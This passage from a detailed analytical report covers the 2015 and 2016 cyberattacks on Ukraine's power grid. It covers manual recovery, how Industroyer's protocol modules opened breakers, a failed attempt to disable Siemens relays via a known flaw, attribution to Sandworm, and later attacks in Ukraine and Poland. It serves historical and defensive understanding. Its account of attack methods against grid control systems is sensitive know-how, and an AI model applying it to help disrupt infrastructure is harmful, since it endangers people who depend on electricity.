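Either most of the load came back within minutes, which contradicts the reported durations, or the two figures measure different things. The second explanation is more likely. Spread over 225,000 customers, 130 MW is about 580 watts each, a reasonable amount for homes and businesses on a December afternoon. But 73 MWh is only about a third of a kilowatt-hour each, which would last 34 minutes at that rate. The ministry may have counted only some of the substations or only one company, or underestimated what customers would have consumed. The 130 MW may also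 combine losses that did not all occur at the same time, but this would not remove the conflict, because each part of the load would still have been off for an hour or more. The companies' load records for that evening would show which explanation is right.

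## Why was the power back within hours?

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They could do this because the intruders had opened the breakers without damaging them and the companies' staff still knew how to run the network without computers. Restoring remote control took far longer.

### Cutting off the intruders

Staff tried to lock the intruders out while breakers were still opening. At 4:10 p.m., 40 minutes after the attack began, one company disabled the administrator account the intruders were using on its operator screens, but they continued with a second one. Whitehead and colleagues report that staff later shut down the whole SCADA system and finally the VPN.

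Disabling an account blocks only one login, and the intruders had spent months collecting them. Shutting down SCADA stopped commands from every account at once. The shutdown didn't open any more breakers, but it kept dispatchers from closing the open ones remotely. In hindsight, shutting off the VPN first would probably have been better, since both of the intruders' routes to the breakers ran through it, but staff may not have known that at the time.

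These steps did little to limit the outage. One company disabled remote access, but only in time to save a single substation. Kyivoblenergo told its customers that the intrusion lasted from 3:30 to 4:30 p.m., according to SANS. By 4:30 the intruders had also run their wiper and ruined the converters, so the intrusion may have ended because they were finished. The shutdown helped more with the recovery, because an intruder who still controls SCADA can reopen a breaker after a crew closes it.

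### Closing the breakers by hand

According to SANS, field staff went to the substations, switched them from "automatic to manual mode" and reclosed the breakers. The companies then ran their networks without SCADA, which was still infected. Kyivoblenergo told customers that everyone had power again by 6:56 p.m., which would make the outage slightly longer than the three hours usually reported.

Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations and had fully restored power 2 hours and 26 minutes after the intrusion ended. That is about five minutes per substation, so several crews must have worked at the same time. If the crews set out at 4:30 p.m. and each visit took an hour, including the drive, each crew could have finished two visits, and the company would have needed 15 crews. The real number may have been lower, because some crews probably left earlier and some 35-kilovolt substations may have regained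 power as soon as a crew restored the larger substation that fed them.

The number of sites mattered because, by the same arithmetic, those 15 crews would have needed 20 hours to visit 300 substations. The intruders operated breakers at just over 50 substations across all three companies. At least 17 local dispatch centres controlled these substations, so each centre had about three to deal with. E-ISAC notes that branch offices traditionally also support line crews, which would have shortened the drives.

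Closing a breaker restores power only if electricity is reaching it. In 2015 it was, because the intruders had attacked the distribution companies and left the power stations and Ukrenergo's transmission network running. The crews had no transformers to replace or lines to repair, so at each site they only had to close the breakers, as they would after ordinary maintenance.

ICS-CERT found that the companies also recovered quickly because they had experience of manual operation, although they had no plan for an attack that used their own control systems against them. This experience probably came from frequent outages. Sobczak and Behr write that many Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for most of the decade after independence, and that the mostly rural areas affected in 2015 were used to losing power. Kessler, a manager at the American power company AES, adds in the 2016 article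 *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that to customers this was an ordinary outage.

It was less ordinary for the dispatchers. A lightning strike usually damages one area and leaves the control room working. In this attack, substations went down across three regions while the dispatchers lost their screens and some of their telephones. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who co-wrote the E-ISAC study, write that Ukrainian operators already knew what to do when equipment failed, but nobody had yet had to ask what to do if someone else was controlling the system. The crews could restore power without an answer because they closed the breakers by hand, which is the same job no matter who opened them.

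### Months without remote control

Lee and Conway object to calling the six-hour recovery a defensive success. The companies had restored power, but they could not yet control the network remotely. On 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, ICS-CERT reported that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations".

ICS-CERT does not specify the constraints. But at any substation with a ruined converter, the dispatcher would have learned of a fault by telephone, and a crew would have had to do the switching that a dispatcher normally does remotely. SANS warned that running a network this way is risky even when the power stays on.

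Sources differ on how long manual operation lasted. Sobczak and Behr reported in July 2016 that the hardest-hit companies had spent "months" in manual mode. Lee and Conway write that the companies lost their automation for almost a year, which would mean until around the second attack. Both accounts may be right, since a company could have restored remote control at some substations long before the last one. Lee and Conway were close to the investigation, but they were writing about ten years later and don't say which companies or how many substations they mean. Lee also runs Dragos, which sells security products to utilities. The evidence only supports saying that manual operation lasted several months, and possibly almost a year.

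The delay was partly due to the companies having to replace the ruined converters and rebuild or replace the computers that KillDisk had erased. E-ISAC advises utilities to work out in advance how many spare devices they would need.

The companies also did not trust their networks, and new equipment would not have solved that problem. The intruders had held administrator accounts for months and had installed several backdoors. If a company reconnected its substations before finding every backdoor, it risked a second blackout.

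A company that had just lost its control room also had good reason to keep its substations on manual control, because the danger was not over. On 19 and 20 January 2016, somebody sent malicious emails to about 100 organizations, including many Ukrainian energy companies, according to Booz Allen. The emails appeared to come from Ukrenergo, and an attached Excel file installed a program that disguised its communications as Gmail traffic. A Ukrainian security consultant told Sobczak and Behr that the imitation was "perfect", which suggested either a lot of work or help from an insider. No further outage followed.

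### Would a more automated grid recover as quickly?

Lee and Conway attribute Ukraine's quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to work manually. In January 2016, SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation "may not be able" to restore large parts of their systems by hand. ICS-CERT later wrote that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation and therefore needs a comprehensive plan for operating or shutting down safely when attackers have taken over a control system. People often cite ICS-CERT for the claim that the American grid would recover less easily, but the SANS warning comes closer to that claim.

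These are informed opinions rather than measurements. None of the three sources compares the number of field staff at American and Ukrainian utilities, or reports how long American crews took to restore a network by hand in an exercise. The sources are also not fully independent, because Lee and Conway worked with SANS on the original investigation.

The reasoning behind the claim is plausible. If a company has used remote control to cut staff, each crew has more sites to visit when remote control fails. Staff who rarely switch equipment by hand get slower at it and make more mistakes. A company may also come to depend on software for things crews once knew, such as which neighbouring line can carry extra load.

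But the Ukrainian companies were automated too. E-ISAC thinks this helped make them interesting targets, because the intruders could open breakers remotely at a number of substations. The companies had also kept people who could work without remote control. So how automated a grid is matters less than whether its owner still has enough trained crews for the number of sites they may have to visit.

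The ability to restore power by hand probably varies widely within the United States. On computer security, Lee and Conway describe some American electric utilities as among the best-protected organizations in the world and some small cooperatives as lacking basic protections. The ranking could be different for manual recovery. A rural cooperative might be easy to break into but still recover quickly if its line workers regularly switch equipment by hand. A large city utility with excellent security might have hundreds of substations and few people who have ever operated one without the control room.

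Kessler is more optimistic about the American grid. He argues that rooftop solar, batteries and microgrids will make a widespread blackout much harder to cause. A microgrid is a small local network that can disconnect from the main grid and run by itself. A hospital or neighbourhood with one could keep its power while crews drove from substation to substation, so long outages would do less harm.

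The concern about crews remains, however, because Kessler's argument is mainly about attacks on large power stations and substations that set off a chain of failures. The 2015 intruders opened breakers at many smaller substations, and customers without a microgrid would still have to wait for somebody to close them. Kessler also expected the grid he described to take many years to develop. For the short term, he recommended that utilities write response plans and practise them with their operations staff.

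A realistic exercise would be better evidence than any of these arguments. A utility could take remote control away from its dispatchers, give them a list of substations that have supposedly lost power, and time crews as they travel to each site and go through the switching steps. This would show how many substations the company could restore in six hours, and at what point it would run out of people.

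### When the equipment is broken

Manual switching also depends on working equipment. E-ISAC warned in 2016 that later attacks might go deeper into control systems and damage equipment, and one theory about the Kyiv attack that December is that the intruders tried to exploit manual restoration itself. Ukraine's experience of missile and drone attacks shows how much physical damage hampers even well-practiced crews.

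Some recoveries have still been quick. On 25 December 2024, Russian missiles cut power in part of the Ivano-Frankivsk region, as Mazurenko (2024) reported in *Russians strike Prykarpattia, part of region left without power*. Prykarpattiaoblenergo had lost substations in the same region in 2015. According to Ukrainian News' *Russia attacks Ivano-Frankivsk Region. Part of the region de-energized*, residents of Ivano-Frankivsk and two other towns lost power, and the head of the regional administration later announced that it was back. The next day's power system bulletin, Ukraine's Ministry of Energy's *Ситуація в енергосистемі на 26 грудня* (2024), reported that crews had restored power to almost 600,000 consumers, more than twice as many as lost it in the 2015 cyberattack.

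Other attacks left damage that crews could not bypass. On 23 December 2025, ten years to the day after the cyberattack, a mass attack left almost all consumers in the Rivne, Ternopil and Khmelnytskyi regions without power. Repairs would begin only when it was safe to work, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Energy's *Ситуація в енергосистемі на 23 грудня* (2025). A week later, more than 75,000 consumers in the Chernihiv region had no electricity after another night of strikes. Every restoration took considerable time and resources, according to the ministry's *Ситуація в енергосистемі на 30 грудня* (2025). In eastern Kyiv and parts of the Kyiv and Odesa regions, the destruction was so extensive that the authorities could not even return to scheduled hourly power cuts.

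## How did the December 2016 attack on Kyiv work, and what was it meant to do?

Just before midnight on Saturday 17 December 2016, intruders opened every circuit breaker at Pivnichna, a Ukrenergo transmission substation north of Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for a little over an hour. The intruders used malware that automatically sent switching commands to the substation's equipment. ESET, which first described the malware, named it Industroyer, and Dragos calls it CRASHOVERRIDE.

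The intruders also tried to disable four of the substation's protective relays, but a programming mistake sent their messages to the wrong addresses. Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, later argued that they had wanted to destroy equipment and that the blackout was only the first step.

### The outage

Ukrenergo said at the time that the outage cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption at that hour. Other accounts often put the loss at 200 MW. The two figures are consistent if the city was drawing about 1,000 MW, which is plausible. Ukraine's average demand was roughly 20,000 MW in December 2015 and Kyiv had about 7% of the population, so its share by population would have been about 1,400 MW. The city probably used less than that because it was near midnight on a Saturday and much of the country's heavy industry is elsewhere. This estimate suggests that 200 MW is about the right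 size but can't confirm it, and someone may have calculated one figure from the other.

If the figure is right, the intruders cut off more load than the 130 MW lost in 2015, but for a much shorter time. Dark Reading's *Ukraine Investigates Possible Cyberattack In Kiev Blackout* (2016), published four days later, described districts without power for several hours. Later accounts agree that the outage lasted about one hour.

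The number of people affected is unknown, and Dragos described it as unspecified in 2017. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian state-connected hacker group Sandworm takes offline Ukraine’s energy grid* gives 700,000 without explaining the source. A fifth of Kyiv's population would be nearly 600,000, so 700,000 is not absurd, but it is at best an estimate.

Ukrenergo did not know at first whether it had been attacked, and its press release listed both hacking and equipment failure as possible causes. A month later, the company told Reuters that a cyberattack had caused the outage (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017, *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack*). Its investigators had found that outside sources had interfered with workstations and SCADA systems linked to the substation.

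The intruders got in much the same way as in 2015, but ESET's analysis of Industroyer in June 2017 showed that they had opened the breakers in a new way. Some early investigators had thought that the intruders simply repeated the 2015 attack. Sophos, a security firm, reported that researchers had again found traces of BlackEnergy 3, and quoted an investigator who told the BBC that the two attacks "were not much different".

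### Getting to the machines that mattered

*Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) gives the most detailed account of the intrusion, drawing on logs and forensic data that earlier analysts did not have. Slowik thinks the intruders may have sent their first phishing emails as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout. They were established on Ukrenergo's office network by October at the latest. Marina Krotofil, a Honeywell researcher who helped investigate, told Polityuk and colleagues that the intruders had probably been inside for six months.

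How the intruders first got in is less certain. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Ukrenergo representatives said they had emailed employees to steal their logins. In *Win32/Industroyer*, ESET's technical study of the malware, Cherepanov (2017) calls the route of infection unknown.

In Slowik's logs, activity on the control network begins on 1 December. The intruders had reached a server that was also connected to the office network. They created two accounts there, one called "admin" and the other the Russian and Ukrainian word for "system", gave them privileges, and switched off the server's event log. This took about a minute, so Slowik concludes that they used a script.

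Little more happened until 12 December, when the intruders began working from a database server on the control network. They also used two similar machines. Slowik thinks these servers collected operating data from the rest of the network. Such a server needs connections to many other machines, including those that control equipment, which made it a useful base for reaching them.

After about two hours of looking around, the intruders tried one administrator password on more than 100 computers in rapid succession. They addressed each computer by name, so they must already have had a list. In Slowik's data, everything they did up to this point relied on stolen passwords and ordinary Windows tools, except for their use of Mimikatz, a freely available program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. He considers the methods so common that a junior penetration tester, someone companies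 hire to break into their own systems, would recognize them.

Between 12 and 15 December the intruders surveyed the network and checked their access. They started moving Industroyer onto selected machines around 16 December and continued the next day, a few hours before the outage.

The machines had to be able to communicate directly with the equipment that operates breakers, and Slowik describes them as one step away from it. Which machines these were and where they stood is not public. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), a second study by the team that investigated the 2015 attack, describes three places where the malware could have run: in the control centre, on a computer attached to the communications network between the control centre and the substations, or inside the substation itself. The study describes the 2016 target as a regional SCADA system and says the attack focused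 on a single substation that steps electricity down from 330 to 110 and then 10 kilovolts.

The intruders seem to have wanted to reach many more machines than they did. Krotofil said in January 2017 that they "attacked more but couldn't achieve all their goals". Dragos later came to the same conclusion from the logs. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that the intruders tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended.

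### The parts of Industroyer

Industroyer is a set of programs that work together. Cherepanov calls the central one the main backdoor. It connected to a server on the internet and let the intruders run programs, copy files, and stop or start services on the infected computer. Every copy he examined was set to connect through the same local network address, which suggests the intruders prepared it for a single organization. A second backdoor, hidden in a working copy of Windows Notepad, would have let them return if someone found the first.

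The intruders may never have needed Industroyer's main backdoor to carry out the attack. Slowik found it on the compromised machines, but the logs he examined show that they used stolen passwords and Windows commands to install and start the rest of the malware. He acknowledges that other evidence could show they used the backdoor.

The launcher waited until a preset date and time, then ran whichever attack module the intruders had chosen. This let them start the attack on several machines at once without being connected to any of them. One or two hours later, depending on the version, the launcher ran a wiper that prevented Windows from starting and overwrote files, including configuration files for substation software made by ABB, a Swiss-Swedish manufacturer. Without backups stored elsewhere, Ukrenergo could not have restored those systems exactly as they had been.

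There were four attack modules, one for each of four protocols:

| Module | What utilities use the protocol for | How the module found its targets |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 101 | Commands to RTUs over serial lines | From a list supplied by the intruders |
| IEC 104 | The same commands over ordinary data networks | From a list supplied by the intruders |
| IEC 61850 | Communication among relays and other devices in a substation | From a list, or by searching the network |
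| OPC DA | Data exchange between control programs from different manufacturers | By searching the computer on which it ran |

All four could change the position of switches and breakers. The intruders needed several because a utility may use one protocol between the control room and the substation and another inside the substation.

Analysts took longer to understand the OPC module. In June 2017, before it had a copy, Dragos suggested that the module sent false status values, so that dispatchers might see an open breaker as closed. Slowik examined the module a year later and found that it switched items on and then off, which would open breakers as the other modules did.

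The launchers contained two dates, 17 and 20 December. The second was for a program that combined the OPC and IEC 61850 modules and was set for 8:30 a.m. Kyiv time. Because this program existed before the first outage, Slowik believes the intruders had planned a second attack from the start. He suggests the program may have been designed to get past an interlock. Some switches cannot safely interrupt a current, because an electric arc would form between their contacts, so an interlock keeps them shut until the breaker beside them has opened. A program that operated the breaker through one protocol and the switch through the other could meet that condition. No outage is known to have followed on 20 December.

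### How the IEC 104 module took over from the controller

In normal operation, one program at the control end exchanges IEC 104 messages with the RTU. Engineers call this program the master.

The IEC 104 module contained its own working master. When the launcher started it, the module read a file where the intruders had listed the RTUs to attack. If they had also named the legitimate master program, the module shut that program down. It then connected to each RTU and began sending commands. Dragos describes this as posing as the new master.

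The module sent its commands in the two stages of select-before-operate, which any program that follows the protocol can complete as easily as a dispatcher's software. The RTU carried out the commands because they were in the correct format and it could not check who had sent them. If the module ran on the computer that normally hosted the master, the commands also came from the usual address. ESET (2017) explains that the malware used the four protocols as designed, so the intruders did not have to look for flaws in them.

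The intruders still had to know which numbered address on an RTU belonged to a breaker. Cherepanov writes that IEC 104 has no specific method for requesting this information. The module could work from a list if the intruders had one, or try a range of addresses and record which ones responded as a switch would. Opening every breaker at a substation takes less knowledge than opening a particular one, because the intruder does not need to know which line each breaker serves.

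In one mode, the module repeated its commands. According to Dragos, if a dispatcher closed a breaker from the control room, the next command would open it again. To stop the commands, staff would have to go to the substation and cut its communications, leaving the equipment in manual operation. Dragos expected this to cause an outage of a few hours.

In another mode, the module could open and close breakers repeatedly. Dragos considered this more dangerous because the disturbance could cause protective relays to disconnect the substation from the rest of the grid. If this happened at several substations at once, the outages might last a few days. None of the accounts says that the intruders used this mode at Pivnichna.

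### Was this an abuse of centralized control?

In 2015 the intruders had operated the breakers themselves, on the dispatchers' own screens or through a copy of the companies' DMS software. In 2016 they wrote their instructions into a file in advance and the launcher started the attack at a set time, so nobody had to be at a screen when the breakers opened. The number of people available no longer limited how many breakers they could open at once.

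The 2015 intruders needed the control software, the DMS, because it turned their clicks into messages that the substations would accept. In 2016, Industroyer produced such messages itself, so its commands bypassed the passwords, user roles and confirmation windows in the operator's software. The malware's IEC 104 module shut down the legitimate master program to take its place.

The 2015 attack abused a centralized management system, but the 2016 attack is better described as an abuse of industrial protocols whose messages carry no proof of who sent them. People sometimes describe both attacks the first way, which is only loosely true for 2016. The intruders did use central servers and an administrator password to spread their programs, and the RTUs accepted remote commands because Ukrenergo ran its substations from a distance. But they did not operate the grid through its management system,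 and if the malware ran inside the substation, which E-ISAC considers possible, its commands did not come from the control centre. The attack also blacked out only one substation, so it is weak evidence of what control over many sites makes possible.

It is not obvious why the intruders used custom malware. E-ISAC observes that someone with such a secure position in the network could probably have opened the breakers with the company's own tools or a simple script. According to Dragos, the developers wanted something they could use at several places, and Kyiv may have been a test or a demonstration. E-ISAC finds this explanation consistent with what it knows.

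### Did Industroyer cause the outage?

ESET and Dragos published their analyses on the same day in June 2017, but Dragos was more certain that the malware, Industroyer, was used in the attack. ESET's Cherepanov called it "very probable" that Industroyer had caused the outage, since it could operate breakers and contained the date of the outage, but wrote that nobody had confirmed it. ESET added in its summary that it is difficult to link malware to an attack without investigating on site. Dragos stated with high confidence that the intruders had used the malware at Kyiv, but did not publish all its reasons.

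That August, an E-ISAC study rated the two firms' analysis of the malware as confirmed, but rated the claim that the malware had contributed to the outage as only "possibly true", three points out of five. Ukrenergo had not said whether it had found Industroyer on its systems, and neither firm claimed to have joined the investigation there. Robert Lee, one of the study's three authors, took no part in the scoring because he ran Dragos.

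Slowik's logs remove most of this doubt, because they show intruders copying Industroyer's modules onto machines in the control network on the day of the outage. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports that Dragos obtained the logs from a government body that the company declined to name. The logs are not public, so other researchers cannot easily check Slowik's reading of them.

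The published times also do not fit together perfectly. Slowik gives one launcher's start time as 22:27 UTC on 17 December, which was 00:27 on 18 December in Kyiv, about half an hour after the breakers opened. Dragos dated its copies of the IEC 104 module and the wiper to shortly after 2:30 a.m. on 18 December, in an unknown time zone. If this is when somebody compiled them from source code into working programs, they existed before the outage only if that person's clock was more than four and a half hours ahead of UTC, which is later than both Kyiv and Moscow time.

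Despite these discrepancies, Industroyer is still by far the best explanation for the outage, because intruders had just installed it on the right network and it was built to open breakers. Slowik lists his start times as examples, so another launcher may have run earlier. The dates of Dragos's two files rest on indirect evidence, because somebody had erased the normal timestamps. However, the copies that analysts have described may not be the ones that opened the breakers at Pivnichna.

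### How widely could someone reuse it?

ESET wrote that attackers could adapt Industroyer "to any environment" and refit it for other kinds of infrastructure. Transport, water and gas systems use some of the same protocols. In a technical study published at the same time, Cherepanov made the slightly narrower claim that attackers could adapt it to any comparable environment.

Dragos took a narrower view of where the malware could be used. It thought attackers could use it immediately in Europe and in parts of the Middle East and Asia. In North America, they would first have to add a module for DNP3, which Dragos considered a small job. It called use in other industries hypothetical. A new protocol module would not be enough there, because the malware's developers had shown no knowledge of how those industries' physical processes work.

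Dragos has the better argument, because a module that can send a valid command to a water pump is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what the pump does or what will happen when it stops. Opening breakers is unusually simple, since opening almost any breaker will interrupt something. An attacker would have to redo much of the work even to move from one power company to another. Dragos notes that two substations belonging to the same company can be almost entirely different, and the IEC 104 module did nothing until someone gave it its targets' addresses. ESET itself reports that the wiper and one attack module were tailored to ABB products, and that the tool for disabling relays worked only on one Siemens range.

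The attack on Kyiv also shows how hard such attacks are to prepare. The intruders had up to eleven months inside Ukrenergo's networks, and their programs still reached fewer machines than intended. In 2017, Dragos estimated that even a well-prepared attack on several sites would cut power for hours, perhaps a few days, and would not be catastrophic. But that estimate depends on the equipment surviving, as it did in 2015.

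### Slowik's theory of a second stage

The short outage puzzled investigators because somebody had spent months on specialized malware, yet Ukrenergo's operators undid its main effect in about an hour. In 2019, Slowik published a new explanation based on the order in which the intruders had used their tools. Dragos summarizes the paper as an argument that the intruders cut the power only to set up an attack on the substation's protection.

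According to Greenberg, the intruders first opened all the breakers. An hour later, they ran the wiper on the substation's computers so that staff could no longer monitor its digital systems. They then tried to disable four protective relays. Slowik believes they expected Ukrenergo's engineers to hurry to restore power by hand, without their usual view of the substation and without knowing that the relays had stopped working. Any damage would have come when the engineers closed the breakers.

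When a short circuit causes a dangerous surge of current, a protective relay detects it and trips a breaker within a fraction of a second. A conductor heats up in proportion to the square of the current, so ten times the normal current produces a hundred times the heat. If the relay does not respond, the current continues until another device interrupts it or the equipment fails. The oil in a large transformer can catch fire, and a replacement transformer can take many months to build and deliver.

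Restoring power without this protection is risky. A fault may have developed undetected while the line was dead, or a crew may have left a safety earthing connection in place. Heaters and refrigerators that have been off for an hour all start together, so the load can be higher than before the outage. Transformers also draw a brief surge of current when switched on. Substations handle all of this routinely, partly because a relay reopens the breaker if something is wrong.

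But disabling a relay does not damage anything by itself. The plan that Slowik describes also needed a fault, an overload or a switching error during the restoration, which the intruders could make more likely but not guarantee. Greenberg notes that even then, backup relays might have prevented a disaster. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik considered it unclear whether the attack would have caused damage even if the tool had worked. In the passage it quotes from his paper, Dragos says that an outage could have lasted "months or longer" if it had.

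Engineers had known for years that an attacker could use a relay to destroy machinery. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by commanding the relay connected to it to operate the generator's breaker at harmful moments. The Kyiv intruders instead wanted to prevent the relays they targeted from operating.

### Why the relays kept working

The tool used a flaw in Siemens SIPROTEC relays (CVE-2015-5374). A single specially formed message could make a relay unresponsive until somebody restarted it by hand. Greenberg describes this state as a sleep mode meant for firmware updates. Siemens had published a fix in July 2015, 17 months before the attack, but many utilities had not installed it.

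This was the only part of the attack on the substation's equipment that depended on a software flaw. Installing the fix would have stopped it, but would not have affected the four modules that opened breakers. Nor would the fix have been a permanent solution, because in 2020 the security company Claroty found another flaw that could disable relays in the SIPROTEC 4 range (*Electrical substations vulnerable to attack*, 2020).

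Slowik's theory depends on which functions stop when the relay becomes unresponsive. If only its network connection failed, the relay would still measure current and trip the breaker. Dragos wrote in 2017 that the flaw was believed to stop the whole relay, although it had not yet been able to examine the tool.

The tool failed because it mishandled network addresses. Computers can store the four numbers of an address in either order, and a program has to convert them to the order the network uses. Slowik found that the tool's developers had left out this conversion, so the tool sent its messages to the relays' addresses written backwards, which did not match any relay at Pivnichna. The developers had also built the list of targets into the program, so the intruders could not correct the problem on the spot by supplying a new list. Greenberg's article mentions only a likely configuration mistake,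 although Slowik's earlier paper had explained the error in detail.

### What can the tools show about intent?

The tool is strong evidence that the intruders wanted to disable relays at this substation, but weaker evidence of why. They had looked up the addresses of four of the relays and used a program whose only purpose was to disable relays.

Slowik first gave a different reason. His 2018 paper discussed the tool under the heading of impeding recovery and suggested that it would disrupt the victims by "inhibiting operator control". This makes sense because modern relays often carry out remote switching commands too. Dragos's 2017 report also suggested that disabling relays could widen the disturbance caused by rapidly switching breakers, and the tool is consistent with all three explanations.

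The order of events favours the 2019 version. The intruders ran the wiper on the substation's computers before they turned to the relays. Dispatchers who have lost those computers can't send commands through the relays, so there would be little point in disabling the relays just to stop them. But the relays could still protect the equipment. The intruders may still have wanted to slow down the recovery, since a crew that noticed the dead relays would have had to restart each one before restoring power.

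The timing fits the theory less well. Ukrenergo restored power little more than an hour after the breakers opened. In Greenberg's account, the wiper ran after an hour and the attack on the relays came later, so the engineers had probably closed most of the breakers before the relays were attacked. The launchers that Slowik described in 2018 waited two hours before running the wiper, which would have been well after power was restored. Disabled relays would still have left the substation unprotected against the next fault, but the engineers would already have finished the dangerous work of restoring power.

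The intruders may have expected a slower recovery. The only precedent was the 2015 attack, when Kyivoblenergo needed about three hours to restore power and some customers waited six. But Kyivoblenergo's crews had to visit 30 substations, compared with one for Ukrenergo. If the intruders had blacked out as many sites as they seem to have planned, an hour or two might have been early enough.

The mistake in the relay tool is also hard to reconcile with Cherepanov's view that Industroyer's developers must have had specialized equipment to write and test it. A single trial against a relay on a network would have shown that the tool's messages never arrived, and people who saw the relay attack as the climax of the operation would presumably have tried it at least once. They may have been in a hurry, or different people may have written different parts. Dragos had already suspected from differences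 in the code that a separate team wrote the core of the IEC 104 module. The relay attack may also have been an extra that nobody had thought much about.

Krotofil, who took part in the investigation, said in January 2017 that the intruders had not achieved all their goals. Her remark came more than two years before Slowik's theory and supports his view that they had planned a larger attack. It does not show that they meant to damage equipment, since they could have fallen short just by blacking out one substation instead of several.

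The attackers most likely targeted the relays after wiping the computers in order to cause physical damage, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. It consists of one tool that did not work and a sequence of events known from logs that only a few people have seen. Dragos's analysts told Greenberg that they could not fully assess whether the plan could have succeeded without knowing what other protection Ukrenergo had at Pivnichna.

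## Who was responsible, and has the method worked again?

The US government and several security firms blame both attacks on Sandworm, a hacking group that US prosecutors identify as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denies running operations of this kind. Intruders have since cut power in Ukraine at least once more, in October 2022. In December 2025, intruders briefly stopped a turbine at a heat and power plant in Poland, an attack that Western governments blame on a different Russian agency.

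### The evidence against Sandworm

The American security firm iSight Partners named the group Sandworm, after creatures in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, because the group's malware contained references to the book. In January 2016 the firm linked the December 2015 outages to Sandworm because the intruders had used BlackEnergy 3. This was weak evidence because other groups had used earlier versions of the program.

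Analysts of the Kyiv attack had more distinctive malware to work with. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists findings by two private companies. Dragos attributes the attack to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which it considers directly associated with Sandworm. In October 2018, ESET reported that a newly discovered backdoor connected Industroyer to TeleBots. TeleBots is ESET's name for the group behind the BlackEnergy attacks and NotPetya, a wiper that spread through hacked Ukrainian accounting software in 2017.

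Similar code is useful evidence, but an attacker can fake it. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained file headers that pointed to a North Korean group, and researchers at the Russian firm Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged them. US prosecutors later blamed Sandworm for that attack too.

On 19 October 2020, US prosecutors announced charges against six men they described as officers of Unit 74455. According to ESET, the Department of Justice alleges that the six prepared and conducted various Sandworm attacks, including the Ukrainian blackouts. The indictment gave names and a military unit, which the security firms could not establish from malware. But it did not include the underlying records, and a grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, a much lower standard than proof at trial. A trial is unlikely while the men stay in Russia.

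In July 2021 the US government added a note to its public alert about the 2015 attack, attributing it to Russian state actors. The note did not name an agency or present evidence.

The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. In June 2026, Vladimir Putin called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless and said they were meant to justify "aggressive plans" against Russia. These general denials do not address the malware or the charges against particular officers.

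Sandworm was probably responsible, since malware analysts and US prosecutors both named it. But they knew of each other's work, so their conclusions are not fully independent. Outsiders can check the malware, which is evidence that the same group carried out several attacks. The public relies mostly on the US government for the claim that this group is Unit 74455.

### Ukraine in 2022

In April 2022, less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm tried to use a new version of its Kyiv malware against a Ukrainian energy company. Netresec's *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis* (2022) found that the developers had written a fixed list of substations into the program, apparently to open their breakers. The developers must therefore have studied the company's network in advance. Ukraine's computer emergency response team stopped the attack.

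Six months later, an attack did cut power. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) describes the findings of the American security firm Mandiant, which also blamed Sandworm. The intruders had been working on the operation since June. They reached the control network of an unnamed energy facility through a system that managed SCADA for its substations, and operated the breakers with tools already there. They then ran data-wiping malware on the office network.

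This was essentially the 2015 method, but it seems to have taken less preparation. Mandiant traced about four months of activity, compared with nine months in 2015 and up to eleven before the Kyiv outage. The intruders may have been active for longer, because Mandiant could not determine how they first got in. Mandiant thought the simpler, more generic tools reflected the faster pace of wartime operations.

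The size and length of the outage are unknown. Russian missiles struck the same city during the cyberattack, and Ukraine was imposing emergency shutdowns that lasted several hours. Nathan Brubaker of Mandiant said the firm could not separate the effects of the cyberattack from those of the missiles and shutdowns. Mandiant also withheld the location. Companies and officials usually keep such details secret so that Russia does not learn how well an attack worked.

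In September 2023, Ukrainian officials reported an unsuccessful attack on another critical energy facility. They blamed Fancy Bear, a group that researchers link to a different GRU unit.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, concludes that the same attacker carried out all the attacks.

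A wind or solar farm of this kind feeds the grid through a usually unstaffed substation that the distribution company monitors remotely. The intruders entered through each site's combined firewall and VPN device, which accepted logins from the internet without a second check such as a code from a phone. Behind it they found RTUs and serial-to-Ethernet converters that still had default passwords. They damaged the RTUs' software so the units stopped working, then changed the converters' passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses.

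The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Dragos, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said the attackers had disabled key equipment beyond repair.

In 2015 the intruders opened breakers before they destroyed the converters. The attackers at the Polish farms went straight to destroying equipment, although CERT Polska thinks they had enough access to disrupt generation. It adds that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had gone offline.

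At the large heat and power plant, somebody had been exploring the network since spring and had copied its password database in July. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the intruders who came late in the year were the same people. On 29 December the intruders tried to spread a wiper, which ESET calls DynoWiper, from the company's domain controller. ESET's security software blocked it. ESET says the intruders altered the wiper twice and tried again the same day, building the last two versions less than an hour apart.

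CERT Polska's January report found no interruption to electricity production. But in August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack the same morning on a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people. The intruders stopped its steam turbine and water treatment system, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity. Operators restarted the plant quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

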